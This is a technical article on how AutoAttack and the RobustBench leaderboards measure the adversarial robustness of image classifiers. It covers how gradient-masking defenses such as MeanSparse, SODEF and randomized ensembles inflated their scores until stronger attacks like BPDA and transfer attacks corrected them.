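Some other checks, such as removing the limit on the perturbation, would have exposed problems that a black-box comparison missed. Accuracy should then fall to zero, because an attacker can turn every picture grey. In Gomes's tests, PGD without a perturbation limit still left Adversarial Interpolation with 4% accuracy. In *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a momentum-based gradient attack with cross-entropy left one classifier with 16% accuracy even when it could change every pixel completely. The researchers concluded, without needing a black-box attack, that the gradients were masked, and they set out to improve APGD.

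Doubling the perturbation limit can also help reveal gradient obfuscation. When Gomes raised it from 8/255 to 16/255, accuracy under PGD fell from 59.0% to 33.0% on one ordinary robust network, but only from 73.5% to 70.0% on Adversarial Interpolation, a much smaller drop than a genuinely robust model should show.

Checking the gradients directly can miss obfuscation if the check uses very small steps. *DRIFT* (2025) compares a defense's computed gradients with the change in loss along ten random directions per image. The two agreed closely, and the paper concludes that the gradients are informative. But the largest step had a total length of only 0.01. In a 224 by 224 pixel image, that changes a typical colour value by about 0.00003, roughly 600 times less than a limit of 4/255 allows. A network's gradients can be accurate at that scale and still mislead an attack that moves further, as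 happens with k-winners-take-all.

Attacks that replace the component obscuring the gradients provide much stronger evidence. *Keep It Real* (2025) found this for a defense that compresses each image before classification. Accuracy was 78.84% under white-box PGD, about the same as without an attack. A black-box version of PGD lowered it to 48.76%, which was enough to show that something was wrong. Showing that the defense had almost no robustness required BPDA, two forms of which left accuracy at 10.94% and 0.98%.

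### Which attack works against which obstacle

Each of AutoAttack's attacks copes with some kinds of obfuscation and fails on others:

| Obstacle | Attacks that fail or do poorly | Attacks that work better | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very large logits | APGD with cross-entropy | APGD with DLR, FAB and, to a lesser extent, Square Attack | Atzmon and colleagues |
| Sharply curved logits | APGD with cross-entropy, Square Attack | Targeted APGD with DLR, targeted FAB | Zhang and Wang |
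| Outputs that jump | FAB and, to a lesser extent, both forms of APGD | Square Attack, especially with restarts | k-winners-take-all |
| Unknown cause | FAB, Square Attack | Both forms of APGD | Chan and colleagues |
| Scores adjusted at test time | All four | Label-only and transfer attacks | CAAA |

The DLR loss fixes most of the known failures on CIFAR-10, including many that researchers might otherwise credit Square Attack with finding. Square Attack is most useful when the network's output jumps, because the gradient then describes only a tiny region, and a better loss or step size can't fix that. AutoAttack has no suitable attack for a defense that changes the scores but not the decisions, so researchers have to add one that ignores the scores or one that starts from the undefended network.

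## How RobustBench uses AutoAttack and flags doubtful scores

RobustBench's organizers can't design a separate attack for every model, so they exclude three kinds that tend to defeat standard attacks and run AutoAttack on the rest. They then use Square Attack's result to decide which scores need a closer look. If someone later finds a stronger attack on a listed model, the organizers add the lower score next to AutoAttack's.

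### From submission to leaderboard

Researchers can submit a model once they have described it in a public paper, even a preprint. They run the evaluation software from Croce and colleagues, which writes the AutoAttack result to a file, and then add details such as the architecture and the robust accuracy reported in their paper. For example, the file for a 2020 model by Rice, Wong and Kolter lists a reported accuracy of 58% and an AutoAttack accuracy of 53.42%. Finally, researchers fill in a request form on the project's GitHub page.

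Developers also have to share the model's checkpoint, the file that holds its trained weights. Those who want to keep it private can email it to the organizers, who then list the model on the leaderboard but leave it out of the Model Zoo, a public collection of downloadable networks. The organizers rerun AutoAttack to confirm the result. They can temporarily list a model without a checkpoint if its developers have run AutoAttack, but they mark the score as unverified and may later remove it.

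Anyone who finds a lower robust accuracy for a listed model can submit it through a second form. The organizers particularly want adaptive attacks, because developers could otherwise tune their defenses to resist AutoAttack. They also plan to replace AutoAttack if another standardized attack consistently beats it on many models with a similar amount of computation. As of 2026, RobustBench still uses AutoAttack for the standard score.

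### Three kinds of model the rules exclude

Croce and colleagues accept a model only if it meets three conditions:

- Its gradients with respect to the image are generally non-zero. Some defenses round the colour values to a few levels, which makes the gradient zero and gradient attacks useless. BPDA can get around this, but someone has to choose a suitable stand-in for each defense, which is hard to standardize.
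- It gives the same output every time for the same image. Averaging gradients over many runs often works against random defenses, but not always. Robust accuracy also needs a different definition if a model can classify the same image correctly on one run and wrongly on the next.
- It doesn't run an optimization loop when it classifies an image. Computing gradients through such a loop is difficult or very expensive, and attackers usually need losses designed by hand for the particular defense.

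The first rule is useful even though Square Attack would run on a model with zero gradients. The organizers consider gradient-free attacks generally weaker than gradient attacks, and a score that depended on Square Attack alone would probably be too high. They also knew of no competitive defense based solely on zero gradients.

Croce and colleagues admit that the rules could bias research against the excluded designs. They think reliable scores for fewer models are worth that risk, and they promise to relax the rules if someone develops a reliable standard test for the other models. They also think that defenses that break the rules and lack a certificate often make gradient attacks harder without adding much robustness.

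The rules allow networks from certified training. RobustBench lists one on CIFAR-10 with a proven robust accuracy of 32.24% and an AutoAttack score of 32.64%. AutoAttack therefore overestimates that network's robust accuracy by at most 0.4 points.

### The warning based on Square Attack

The k-winners-take-all defense meets all three conditions, yet AutoAttack greatly overestimated its robustness. The only sign of this was that robust accuracy dropped by more than 10 points when Square Attack ran after the gradient attacks.

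Croce and colleagues added a warning to AutoAttack that appears when Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points after the three gradient attacks have run. On the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, this means Square Attack broke more than 20 images that the gradient attacks had not.

The warning doesn't change the score, but it means that AutoAttack may have overestimated the model's robustness. Users may then need an adaptive attack, although restarting Square Attack was enough for k-winners-take-all. On the leaderboard, the organizers mark entries that triggered the warning and encourage other researchers to attack them.

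The threshold is very low, since the drop on k-winners-take-all was more than 50 times larger. Some accurate scores could trigger the warning, perhaps including the one for the certified MNIST network from Zhang and colleagues. False alarms are probably rarer on CIFAR-10, where Square Attack seldom lowers the scores of ordinary adversarially trained networks any further.

The absence of a warning is weaker evidence, because the warning can't appear if Square Attack fails on the same images as the gradient attacks. Two CIFAR-10 entries in RobustBench use MeanSparse, an operator added to an already trained network. Neither entry has a warning, although APGD with BPDA lowered their scores by 2.2 and 3.1 points.

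AutoAttack also warns users if a model appears to break one of the three rules, by checking for zero gradients, random outputs and optimization loops. Its developers added these automatic checks in September 2021, according to a copy of its documentation on the software index Ecosyste.ms. The checks can alert a researcher who runs the standard version instead of rand on a randomized defense.

### What the columns mean

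Each row on RobustBench gives two figures for robust accuracy. "AutoAttack robust accuracy" is the result of the standard test. "Best known robust accuracy" is the lowest result from AutoAttack or any other recorded evaluation, and it determines the model's rank. The two are equal for 82 of the 98 robust CIFAR-10 models, often because nobody has submitted a lower result, so equal figures don't mean that outside researchers have confirmed the score.

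Confusing the AutoAttack column with the best known accuracy column can change which model appears best. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) calls a MeanSparse network the most robust CIFAR-10 model, with 75.28%, which is its AutoAttack score. Its best known accuracy is 73.10%, which puts it second, behind a network with 73.71% in both columns.

A third column, "AA eval. potentially unreliable", shows whether AutoAttack's result is in doubt. In 2026, only k-winners-take-all and SODEF appear to be flagged on the CIFAR-10 board. SODEF adds a neural differential-equation block to an adversarially trained network, and adversarial examples transferred from that underlying network helped lower its score from 71.28% to 64.20%. No model on the CIFAR-100 board seems to be flagged.

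The column reads "Unknown" for 31 of the robust CIFAR-10 models and six of the CIFAR-100 models. All of them come from papers published in 2021 or earlier, so the organizers probably tested them before the warning existed. They include Feature Scatter and Adversarial Interpolation, whose gradients made APGD with cross-entropy less effective, and Wang and Zhang's network, which has a score of 29.35%. In Croce and Hein's 2020 results, the whole ensemble reduced that network's accuracy by 1.84 points more than the ensemble's best gradient attack did alone. Square Attack could have accounted for enough of that gap to trigger the warning, so "Unknown" doesn't mean "no".

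### The leaderboards in 2026

The table compares the number of entries Croce and colleagues reported in 2021 with the number of robust models Bunzel counted in 2026. The last two columns describe the model whose best known robust accuracy is highest.

| Board | Entries in 2021 | Robust models in 2026 | Highest robust accuracy | Its accuracy on unaltered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity, ε = 8/255 | 63 | 98 | 73.71% | 93.68% |
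| CIFAR-10, L2, ε = 0.5 | 18 | 20 | 84.97% | 95.54% |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity, ε = 8/255 | 14 | 38 | 42.66% | 75.22% |
| ImageNet, L-infinity, ε = 4/255 | 6 | 30 | 59.68% | 78.62% |

The newest models on these boards come from 2024 papers, so comparing a new defense only with the leaderboard misses about two years of work. Researchers still use AutoAttack routinely, however.

On the main CIFAR-10 board, the best model from 2021 or earlier has a robust accuracy of 66.56%, about 7 points below the current leader. The leader is a very large network from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained with an additional 300 million synthetic images. RobustBench's "Extra data" column doesn't count these images, so readers have to check the notes under each title to see how much synthetic data a model used.

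The organizers also keep failed defenses on the leaderboard. Four models published as robust score below 2% under AutoAttack, and one scores exactly 0%.

A high rank usually comes with lower accuracy on unaltered images. Bunzel compared the robust models with ordinarily trained networks of the same or a similar architecture and found average losses of 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 under the L-infinity limit, 17.5 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet. About half of the comparisons use a similar architecture because no published accuracy was available for an ordinary network with exactly the same one.

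### How repeatable the scores are

Because AutoAttack searches partly at random, its score can vary from run to run. To measure how much, Croce and colleagues tested four models with four random seeds each, using a single V100 graphics processor:

| Dataset and limit | Network | Mean robust accuracy | Standard deviation in points | Hours per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity | WideResNet-28-10 | 62.82% | 0.016 | 11.8 |
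| CIFAR-10, L2 | WideResNet-28-10 | 78.80% | 0.000 | 15.1 |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity | WideResNet-34-10 | 28.84% | 0.018 | 6.6 |
| ImageNet, L-infinity | ResNet-18 | 25.31% | 0.010 | 1.6 |

A deviation of 0.018 points is about two images out of 10,000, far too small to trigger the 0.2-point warning by chance. The running time depends mostly on the size of the network, the dataset and the number of images still classified correctly after the early attacks. The ImageNet run was short partly because the organizers use only a fixed set of 5,000 of the 50,000 validation images.

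These results show that AutoAttack's scores vary little between runs, but they don't show that the scores are accurate. The test also didn't include k-winners-take-all, whose score may vary more because it depends heavily on Square Attack.

Library versions can affect a model's measured accuracy more than the random seed does. On ImageNet, switching between versions of PyTorch and torchvision changed a model's accuracy on unaltered images by up to 0.16 points, or eight images. Croce and colleagues now specify which versions to use, and they don't expect the overall ranking to depend on them. But the top two ImageNet models in the Model Zoo are only 0.12 points apart, or six images, so their order means little.

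ImageNet scores are also harder to compare because the organizers let each model resize and crop the images in its own way. The limit is 4/255 for every model, but the attacker can change more colour values when a model takes larger images.

### The objection from Lorenz and colleagues

Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2021) argue in *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* that the test is unrealistically strong. In their view, AutoAttack's changes at 8/255 are so easy to detect that a real system could reject nearly all of the altered images. They also doubt that results on CIFAR-10's small images apply to larger ones.

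They trained a WideResNet-28-10 in the ordinary way on several datasets and attacked it with AutoAttack and five other methods. They then built a simple detector that uses a Fourier transform to measure how much coarse and fine pattern an image contains, and passes the result to a standard classifier such as a random forest. One version of the detector uses only the image, and another uses the network's internal activations.

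For each attack, they multiplied its success rate by the share of altered images that the detector missed. The table gives the result in percent for the random forest that looks only at the image:

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet, 32 pixels wide | ImageNet, 64 pixels | ImageNet, 128 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack, ε = 8/255 | 0.0 | 11.0 | 4.3 | 0.7 |
| PGD | 0.0 | 11.7 | 4.3 | 2.7 |
| DeepFool | 53.3 | 53.0 | 48.3 | 51.7 |
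| Carlini and Wagner's attack | 42.7 | 48.3 | 46.0 | 41.3 |

AutoAttack fooled the network on every image in these tests, but the detector caught nearly all of the altered images from CIFAR-10 and from the largest ImageNet pictures. DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack were much harder to detect. Both search for a very small change that fools the network, while AutoAttack's APGD tries to raise the loss as much as the limit on the size of the change allows.

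Much of the difference therefore seems to come from the limit. When Lorenz and colleagues reduced it to 1/255 on 64-pixel ImageNet pictures, AutoAttack still fooled the network on 99.95% of images, and 54.6% both fooled it and escaped detection, a higher share than for DeepFool. The smaller limit helped AutoAttack evade detection less on CIFAR-10, where only 14.9% did both. The detector that used internal activations still caught about 94% of the altered 64-pixel pictures at 1/255, so the case for detection doesn't depend entirely on large changes.

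Their measure also ignores false alarms. If the test set had equal numbers of altered and unaltered images, the published F1 scores, which combine missed detections and false alarms, imply that the image-only detector wrongly rejected about 8% of unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures. They also imply that it wrongly rejected about a third of unaltered ImageNet pictures at 32 and 128 pixels, more than most real systems could accept. The detector that used internal activations wrongly rejected about 3% or less of unaltered ImageNet pictures.

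A more serious limitation is that Lorenz and colleagues tested only ordinary networks, whereas RobustBench ranks networks trained to resist attacks. Fooling a robust network takes larger changes to the input, so DeepFool and Carlini and Wagner's attack would probably be easier to detect on robust networks too. None of the attacks was designed to evade the detector, either, and Carlini and Wagner had already shown in 2017 that attacks designed to evade detectors can often succeed.

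The study is good evidence that an attacker facing a detector shouldn't use AutoAttack unchanged at 8/255, but it doesn't show that RobustBench's scores are wrong. An adversarial example that a detector could catch is still an allowed image that the network misclassifies, so it counts against robust accuracy.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a comparison of image classifiers, cites this objection and uses FGSM and PGD instead of AutoAttack for its main results. Its more practical reason is that AutoAttack reduced nearly all networks without adversarial training to below 10% accuracy, which left little to compare. Weaker attacks can separate such networks, but the differences may disappear under a stronger attack. Two of the paper's training setups seemed to improve robustness under FGSM and PGD but not under AutoAttack, though the differences weren't statistically significant.

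The organizers agree that the benchmark has limited relevance to real attacks. Croce and colleagues state that a good score "does not guarantee the safety" of a model in real use. Small changes to individual pixels can be a realistic threat when an attacker can submit an image file directly, but physical attacks are usually quite different. They advise anyone deploying a model to work out which kinds of robustness their application needs.

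## Leaderboard scores that stronger attacks later lowered

On the CIFAR-10 leaderboard for the L-infinity limit, RobustBench lists a best known robust accuracy below the AutoAttack score for 16 of 98 robust models. Eleven are conventionally trained networks whose scores fell by at most 0.13 points. MixedNUTS, a mixture of two networks, lost 0.37 points. Two networks with the MeanSparse operator lost 2.18 and 3.14 points, SODEF lost 7.08, and k-winners-take-all lost 11.10. On the CIFAR-100 leaderboard, a third MeanSparse network lost 2.53 points, and three other models lost at most 0.11.

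MeanSparse and SODEF are additions to networks that other researchers had already trained to be robust. Those base networks have their own entries, so it is possible to check what each addition achieved. The table gives robust accuracy in percent:

| Addition | Base network, best known | With the addition, AutoAttack | With the addition, best known | Apparent change | Change after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
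| MeanSparse on WideResNet-94-16, CIFAR-10 | 73.71 | 75.28 | 73.10 | +1.57 | −0.61 |
| MeanSparse on RaWideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-10 | 71.07 | 72.08 | 68.94 | +1.01 | −2.13 |
| MeanSparse on WideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-100 | 42.66 | 44.78 | 42.25 | +2.12 | −0.41 |
| SODEF on WideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-10 | 66.56 | 71.28 | 64.20 | +4.72 | −2.36 |

Under AutoAttack, all four additions seemed to make their base network more robust. After the stronger attacks, all four score below it.

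These figures are upper bounds, so they don't strictly prove that the additions did harm. A better attack on a base network could lower its figure too. But to reverse the comparison on the first row, that attack would have to remove more than 0.61 points, over four times the largest correction to any conventionally trained network on the CIFAR-10 board. SODEF did improve accuracy on unaltered images, from 92.23% for its base network to 93.73%. The MeanSparse networks are slightly less accurate than their base networks on unaltered images as well as under attack.

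### How MeanSparse hides part of the gradient

MeanSparse changes a finished network without retraining it. A feature is one of the numbers that a network computes between its layers. For each channel of features, MeanSparse takes the average value μ over the training images and a threshold t, which is a multiple of the standard deviation. It then replaces every feature a that lies close to the average:

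output = μ if |a − μ| ≤ t, and a otherwise

The idea is that small variations around the average contribute little to the right answer but give an attacker many small changes to combine. Erasing them should therefore weaken the attack and reduce accuracy only slightly.

Suppose μ is 1.0, t is 0.2 and a feature has the value 1.10. The operator outputs 1.0. If an attacker changes the image so that the feature rises to 1.15, the output is still 1.0, so the derivative is zero and APGD gets no information from this feature. If the feature reaches 1.25, the output jumps to 1.25. The attacker may well be able to raise the feature that far, but the gradient doesn't indicate that this would help.

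Features outside the band still pass on their derivatives, so the network's gradient is incomplete but not zero. MeanSparse therefore meets RobustBench's rule about non-zero gradients, and APGD still works fairly well against it.

BPDA restores the missing part of the gradient, usually by replacing the operator with the identity function in the backward pass. This is a good approximation here because the operator never moves a feature by more than t. The attack then receives roughly the gradient of the base network, including the features in the band, and checks success on the real network. No equally close approximation was available for k-winners-take-all. RobustBench attributes all three lower MeanSparse scores to both versions of APGD with BPDA.

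*Adversarial Attacks in Weight-Space Classifiers* (2025) describes a similar outcome for a very different design. Its classifier takes in the parameters of a small network fitted to each image rather than the image's pixels. Ordinary gradient attacks did badly against it on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, two sets of small grayscale images, but BPDA with five restarts lowered accuracy significantly. The paper concludes that the design mainly obscures the directions an attacker needs rather than removing them.

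The MeanSparse scores came from AutoAttack alone. A developer who posts on GitHub as mrteymoorian (2024), in *[New Model] &lt;Amini2024MeanSparse&gt;* submitted five models to RobustBench as the new state of the art on four boards. The submission lists AutoAttack as the evaluation method for all five. Besides the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 scores, the developer claimed 87.28% under the L2 limit on CIFAR-10 and 62.12% on ImageNet. RobustBench's highest best known accuracies on those two boards in 2026 are 84.97% and 59.68%, so no model ranks at the claimed level there either.

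The request also says that an earlier MeanSparse model ranked second on the main CIFAR-10 leaderboard at the time. The MeanSparse model with an AutoAttack score of 72.08% fits that description and now ranks seventh.

### SODEF and the problem of which images to transfer

Kang, Ding and colleagues (2021), in *Stable Neural ODE with Lyapunov-Stable Equilibrium Points for Defending Against Adversarial Attacks*, designed SODEF to cancel small disturbances inside the network. The base network first turns the image into a list of features z(0). An extra block then lets these features evolve for a time T according to a differential equation,

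dz/dt = f(z)

where f is a small trained network. The final layer classifies the result, z(T). A block of this kind is called a neural ODE, short for ordinary differential equation.

An equilibrium is a point where f(z) = 0, so features that start there stay there. If it is stable, features that start nearby drift towards it. In one dimension, the equation dz/dt = −(z − z*) has a stable equilibrium at z*, and after time T the distance from z* is e^(−T) times what it was at the start. With T = 5, which Kang and colleagues used for their CIFAR-10 test with a robust base network, less than 1% of a disturbance remains.

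Kang and colleagues add penalties during training to get the same behaviour with hundreds of features. One keeps f close to zero at the features of the training images. The others push the diagonal entries of f's derivative matrix to be negative and larger in magnitude than the rest of their row combined, which guarantees stability. They also prove that a continuous f generally can't make every feature vector a stable equilibrium, so they aim for features that lie near one.

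The argument covers only small changes to the features. But a small change to the image can move the features a long way, which is how adversarial examples work, and the block may then pull them towards the equilibrium of a wrong class. The contraction also shrinks derivatives, which makes the gradient harder to use.

The 2021 paper contains some signs of this. Kang and colleagues added the block to an EfficientNet image classifier and tested it on CIFAR-100 under an L2 limit with different integration times T. AutoAttack left 4.33% accuracy at T = 6, 30.66% at T = 7 and 78.80% at T = 8. A 74-point jump from slightly longer integration looks more like vanishing gradients than robustness. In another experiment, on CIFAR-10 with a large perturbation limit, PGD left 55.59% accuracy, while PGD examples made on an unrelated ResNet-18 left 34%. Kang and colleagues mention gradient masking as a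 possible reason for the second result.

In their CIFAR-10 test, they ran AutoAttack on SODEF directly and also transferred AutoAttack's output from the base network, which was trained with TRADES. Even with both attacks, SODEF seemed to raise robust accuracy at 8/255 from 53.69% to 57.76%.

*Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022) found that Kang and colleagues' transfer attack was much weaker than it looked. AutoAttack fails on more than half of the images against the TRADES network, and it returns those images unchanged, so most of the images that Kang and colleagues transferred were unaltered. AutoAttack also stops altering an image once the network misclassifies it, so even its successful images may only just cross the decision boundary.

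Croce, Gowal and colleagues therefore ran APGD on the TRADES network for 100 iterations with three losses, kept the image with the highest loss whether or not it fooled that network, and tested these images on SODEF. The table gives robust accuracy on 1,000 images:

| Limit | TRADES network alone | SODEF, transferred AutoAttack images | SODEF, transferred APGD images |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity, 8/255 | 53.9% | 60.9% | 52.2% |
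| L2, 0.5 | 59.1% | 66.8% | 58.2% |

The two transfer attacks start from the same network, but their results differ by almost 9 points. Much of the difference comes from images on which the attack failed against the base network. These images also help explain how SODEF can score below its base network. They often lie just on the correct side of the base network's decision boundary, and because SODEF's boundary is slightly different, some of them fall on the wrong side of it.

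Transferred attacks also overestimated the robustness of a defense by Mao and colleagues that adjusts the image before classifying it. Its accuracy was 67.0% on transferred AutoAttack images and 63.9% on transferred APGD images. An attack on the full defense lowered accuracy to 58.4%, one point below the base network's 59.4%. Four of the nine defenses in the 2022 study were weaker than the robust networks they were supposed to improve.

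RobustBench used the same kind of transfer to correct its SODEF entry. The block seems to do almost nothing on other base networks. *Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense* applied SODEF to three of them, took the worst result of nine attacks for each image, and reports changes of −0.34, +0.50 and −0.07 points.

### Why the Square Attack warning missed MeanSparse

An older copy of the CIFAR-10 leaderboard, on Nicholas Carlini's web page *Initial Query*, shows AutoAttack's warning for SODEF and k-winners-take-all but not for MixedNUTS. The current tables show no warning for any of the three MeanSparse networks.

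Since there was no warning, on each MeanSparse network Square Attack can have broken at most 20 images that the gradient attacks had missed. APGD with BPDA later broke at least 218 more images on the first network, 314 on the second and 253 on the third. Square Attack therefore found fewer than one in ten of the vulnerable images that AutoAttack's gradient attacks had missed.

The results from Kang and colleagues help explain why. The table gives the accuracy that each attack left on the TRADES network, without and with SODEF:

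| Attack | L-infinity, without | L-infinity, with | L2, without | L2, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APGD with cross-entropy | 56.08% | 70.90% | 61.74% | 74.35% |
| Targeted APGD | 53.70% | 64.15% | 59.22% | 68.55% |
| Targeted FAB | 54.18% | 82.92% | 60.31% | 83.15% |
| Square Attack | 59.12% | 62.21% | 72.65% | 76.02% |
| AutoAttack | 53.69% | 57.76% | 59.42% | 67.75% |

On the plain TRADES network under the L-infinity limit, accuracy is 5.4 points higher under Square Attack than under targeted APGD, so Square Attack is the weaker of the two. Adding SODEF raised accuracy by 10.5 points under targeted APGD but by only 3.1 points under Square Attack, which made Square Attack the strongest single attack.

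MeanSparse seems to be such a case. It reduced AutoAttack's success rate by only 2 or 3 points, so even with its gradients partly masked, APGD probably still did better than Square Attack's random search on nearly every image. The warning is more sensitive than the comparison in the table because it counts individual images instead of comparing averages. But it still depends on Square Attack, which is usually weak on this kind of network.

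Under the L2 limit, Square Attack starts 13.4 points behind the gradient attacks, and SODEF weakened them too little to reverse the order. A researcher comparing the two kinds of attack would have seen the normal ranking, even though SODEF's apparent gain of 8 points was just as false.

The table also suggests a better way to use Square Attack when someone adds a component to an existing network, by comparing the accuracy gain against it with the gain against gradient attacks. SODEF improved accuracy by 9 to 29 points against each gradient attack but by only about 3 points against Square Attack, under both limits. A much larger gain against gradient attacks is suspicious even if Square Attack is the weaker attack overall. This comparison wouldn't work everywhere. In the CIFAR-100 experiment, the EfficientNet without any ODE block kept 84.52% accuracy against Square Attack and 0.00% against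 AutoAttack, so an added component had little room to improve accuracy against Square Attack.

### MixedNUTS and the small corrections

MixedNUTS combines an accurate but fragile ResNet-152 with a robust WideResNet-70-16. It passes the robust network's output scores through a nonlinear function before mixing, so that the robust network's confident answers carry more weight. The developers' own evaluation lowered the model's leaderboard score from 70.08% to 69.71%, using an attack that RobustBench lists as "Adaptive AutoAttack". On CIFAR-100, the same kind of evaluation lowered the score from 41.91% to 41.80%. AutoAttack gave no warning for either model.

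There is still a reason to use MixedNUTS after this correction, because its purpose is to recover accuracy on unaltered images. Its robust half appears to be a network that has 70.69% robust accuracy on its own. Compared with that network, MixedNUTS loses about 1 point of robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and gains 1.9 points of accuracy on unaltered images. On CIFAR-100, it loses 0.9 points of robust accuracy and gains 7.9 points on unaltered images.

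The eleven smallest corrections on CIFAR-10 all come from three papers that used MultiTargeted, a form of PGD that aims at each wrong class in turn, after AutoAttack. The largest of the eleven, from 58.63% to 58.50%, is 13 images out of 10,000, and the median is four images. Some of these differences may not be due to MultiTargeted. In *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness*, it did not change the scores of the strongest models, yet RobustBench lists one of them at 66.58% under AutoAttack and 66.56% from the original evaluation, a two-image difference that could easily arise between two runs of AutoAttack.

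*Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense* tested 11 conventionally trained networks for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet with nine attacks, including AutoAttack, label-only attacks and transfer attacks. Taking the worst result for each image lowered robust accuracy by at most 0.09 points compared with AutoAttack alone, and made no difference on the two ImageNet networks. MALT, a newer gradient attack, lowered the scores of two CIFAR-100 networks from 2023 by only 0.01 and 0.06 points.

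### Corrections since 2025

The MeanSparse corrections are the most recent large ones on the two boards. The request from August 2024 still describes an uncorrected ranking, so at least the correction from 72.08% to 68.94% must have come later. The newest models on the boards date from 2024, so there are few recent defenses whose scores could be corrected.

One correction, from January 2025, raised a defense's measured robustness instead of lowering it. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* examines an adaptive attack on a defense by Fort and Lakshminarayanan, which combines predictions from several resolutions of the same image. The attack was supposed to change colour values by at most 8/255, but a coding mistake let it change them by up to 160/255, 20 times the limit. With the proper limit, the defense kept what the note calls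 "non-trivial robustness".

An attack that changes images by more than the allowed amount would corrupt a column of lowest known scores, since one wrong result can replace many correct ones. If the attackers publish their altered images, anyone can easily catch the error by measuring the largest change.

### Have defenses adapted to AutoAttack?

When researchers know the test in advance, defenses may come to resist it more than they resist attacks in general. RobustBench's organizers request adaptive attacks as a precaution against this, but they don't claim to have shown that it has happened.

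A developer could publish an inflated score without intending to cheat. Suppose they try 20 thresholds for an operator like MeanSparse, and none makes the network more robust, but each hides a different amount of the gradient. The threshold with the highest AutoAttack score will then be one that hinders the attack most. It would be normal practice to keep that threshold, but the published score would overstate the network's robustness.

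The MeanSparse submission is consistent with over-adaptation. It replaces an earlier model with one that has a higher AutoAttack score, 72.78%, and reports no other attack. But a developer who had really improved a defense would have submitted the same form. Evidence of over-adaptation would have to come from how the model was selected, such as a record of many versions in which the AutoAttack score rose while accuracy under a BPDA attack stayed flat. None of the corrections on the leaderboard includes such a record.

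A large gap between the two columns isn't enough either. The largest gap is for k-winners-take-all, which Xiao and colleagues published in 2019, before AutoAttack existed. SODEF's developers also ran a transfer attack in addition to the standard test, but most of the images in it were unaltered. Ordinary gradient obfuscation and a weak follow-up test can explain both results.

Additional attacks hardly changed the accuracy of networks that use conventional adversarial training wherever researchers tried them, even though the leading CIFAR-10 scores rose by almost 30 points between the model from Mądry and colleagues and the current leader. However, most of these attacks are close relatives of APGD, and RobustBench lists only an AutoAttack evaluation for the current leader, at 73.71%.

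All five CIFAR-10 corrections of more than 0.2 points are for models that change the network's computation, through a different activation function, an ODE block, an operator on the features or a rule for mixing two networks. *Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense* reports another case. One version of its defense, without added noise, raised a network's AutoAttack score from 56.17% to 59.00%, but accuracy under all nine attacks was 56.12% both with and without the defense. An AutoAttack result therefore most needs a second attack when adding a component to an existing robust network raises the score by a few points. The first tests to run are transferring APGD images from the base network and applying BPDA through the new component.

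## Randomized and score-altering defenses that weaken Square Attack

Square Attack doesn't use gradients, but it has to compare the network's scores accurately. A defense can disrupt this comparison by making the network's output random, or by altering the scores without changing the predicted class. This makes adversarial examples harder to find but doesn't remove them. If the defense also makes the gradient attacks fail, AutoAttack has no working attack left, and the robust accuracy it reports can be more than 70 percentage points too high.

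### Why noise stops a random search

Suppose the current image has a margin of 1.50 and a new square would lower it to 1.45. A deterministic network returns exactly these values, so the attack keeps the square. If each reading instead has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.20, the difference between two readings has a standard deviation of about 0.28 (0.20 × √2), more than five times the true improvement. If the errors are normally distributed, the attack has a 57% chance of keeping this helpful square and a 43% chance of keeping a harmful one that raises the margin by 0.05.

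Squares that hurt the attack usually outnumber those that help it. If one square in ten lowers the margin by 0.05 and the other nine raise it by 0.05, only 13% of the squares the attack keeps are improvements. Averaging the results of 20 queries per image raises that share to 29% but requires 20 times as many queries at every step.

The standard attack does worse than this because it doesn't measure the current image again. It compares each candidate with the lowest margin recorded so far, which noise may have made too low. If the image with a true margin of 1.50 once gave a reading of 1.10, the better image at 1.45 has only a 4% chance of giving a lower reading, and the search nearly stops.

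In their 2020 tests, Croce and Hein used a version of Square Attack that averaged 20 forward passes per step. To save time, they ran 1,000 iterations instead of 5,000, which still required 20,000 passes per image. They report a result from this version for just one defense, a randomized ensemble by Wang and colleagues, where it reduced accuracy only from 82.39% to 78.61%. APGD with cross-entropy and averaged gradients reduced it to 48.81%. On a deterministic network with similar accuracy on unaltered images (83.34%), the ordinary Square Attack reduced accuracy to 53.32%.

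The released rand version of AutoAttack includes only APGD. This is enough to test a randomized model with useful gradients, like the one from Wang and colleagues, but not one that also masks its gradients.

### A front end that masks gradients, with and without randomness

In *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa built and tested randomized ensembles of three classifiers, each with a gradient-masking denoising front end. The ensemble picks one member at random for every query, so two consecutive queries can reach different networks, and their outputs can easily differ by more than the effect of one square.

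The table gives the accuracy of ordinarily trained ResNet-18 networks on 500 CIFAR-10 images at 8/255. Accuracy without an attack was 91% or 92% in every row.

| Model | PGD | Square Attack | PGD with BPDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 0% | 1% | not run |
| One network with front end | 88% | 1% | 0% |
| Random ensemble of three | 2% | 76% | not run |
| Random ensemble of three, with front ends | 89% | 74% | 3% |

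A model resisted both PGD and Square Attack only when it combined the front end, which stopped PGD, with the randomness, which stopped Square Attack. The combined model had almost no real robustness, yet it kept 70% accuracy even against APGD with averaged gradients followed by Square Attack.

The gap was wider when the classifiers behind the front ends had some adversarial training. With training at 2/255, the researchers measured these accuracies at 8/255:

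| Stage | One network with front end | Random ensemble with front ends |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 95.2% | 94.4% |
| After the gradient attacks | 92.4% | 92.4% |
| After Square Attack as well | 41.0% | 90.8% |
| Transfer attack | 15.2% | 18.2% |

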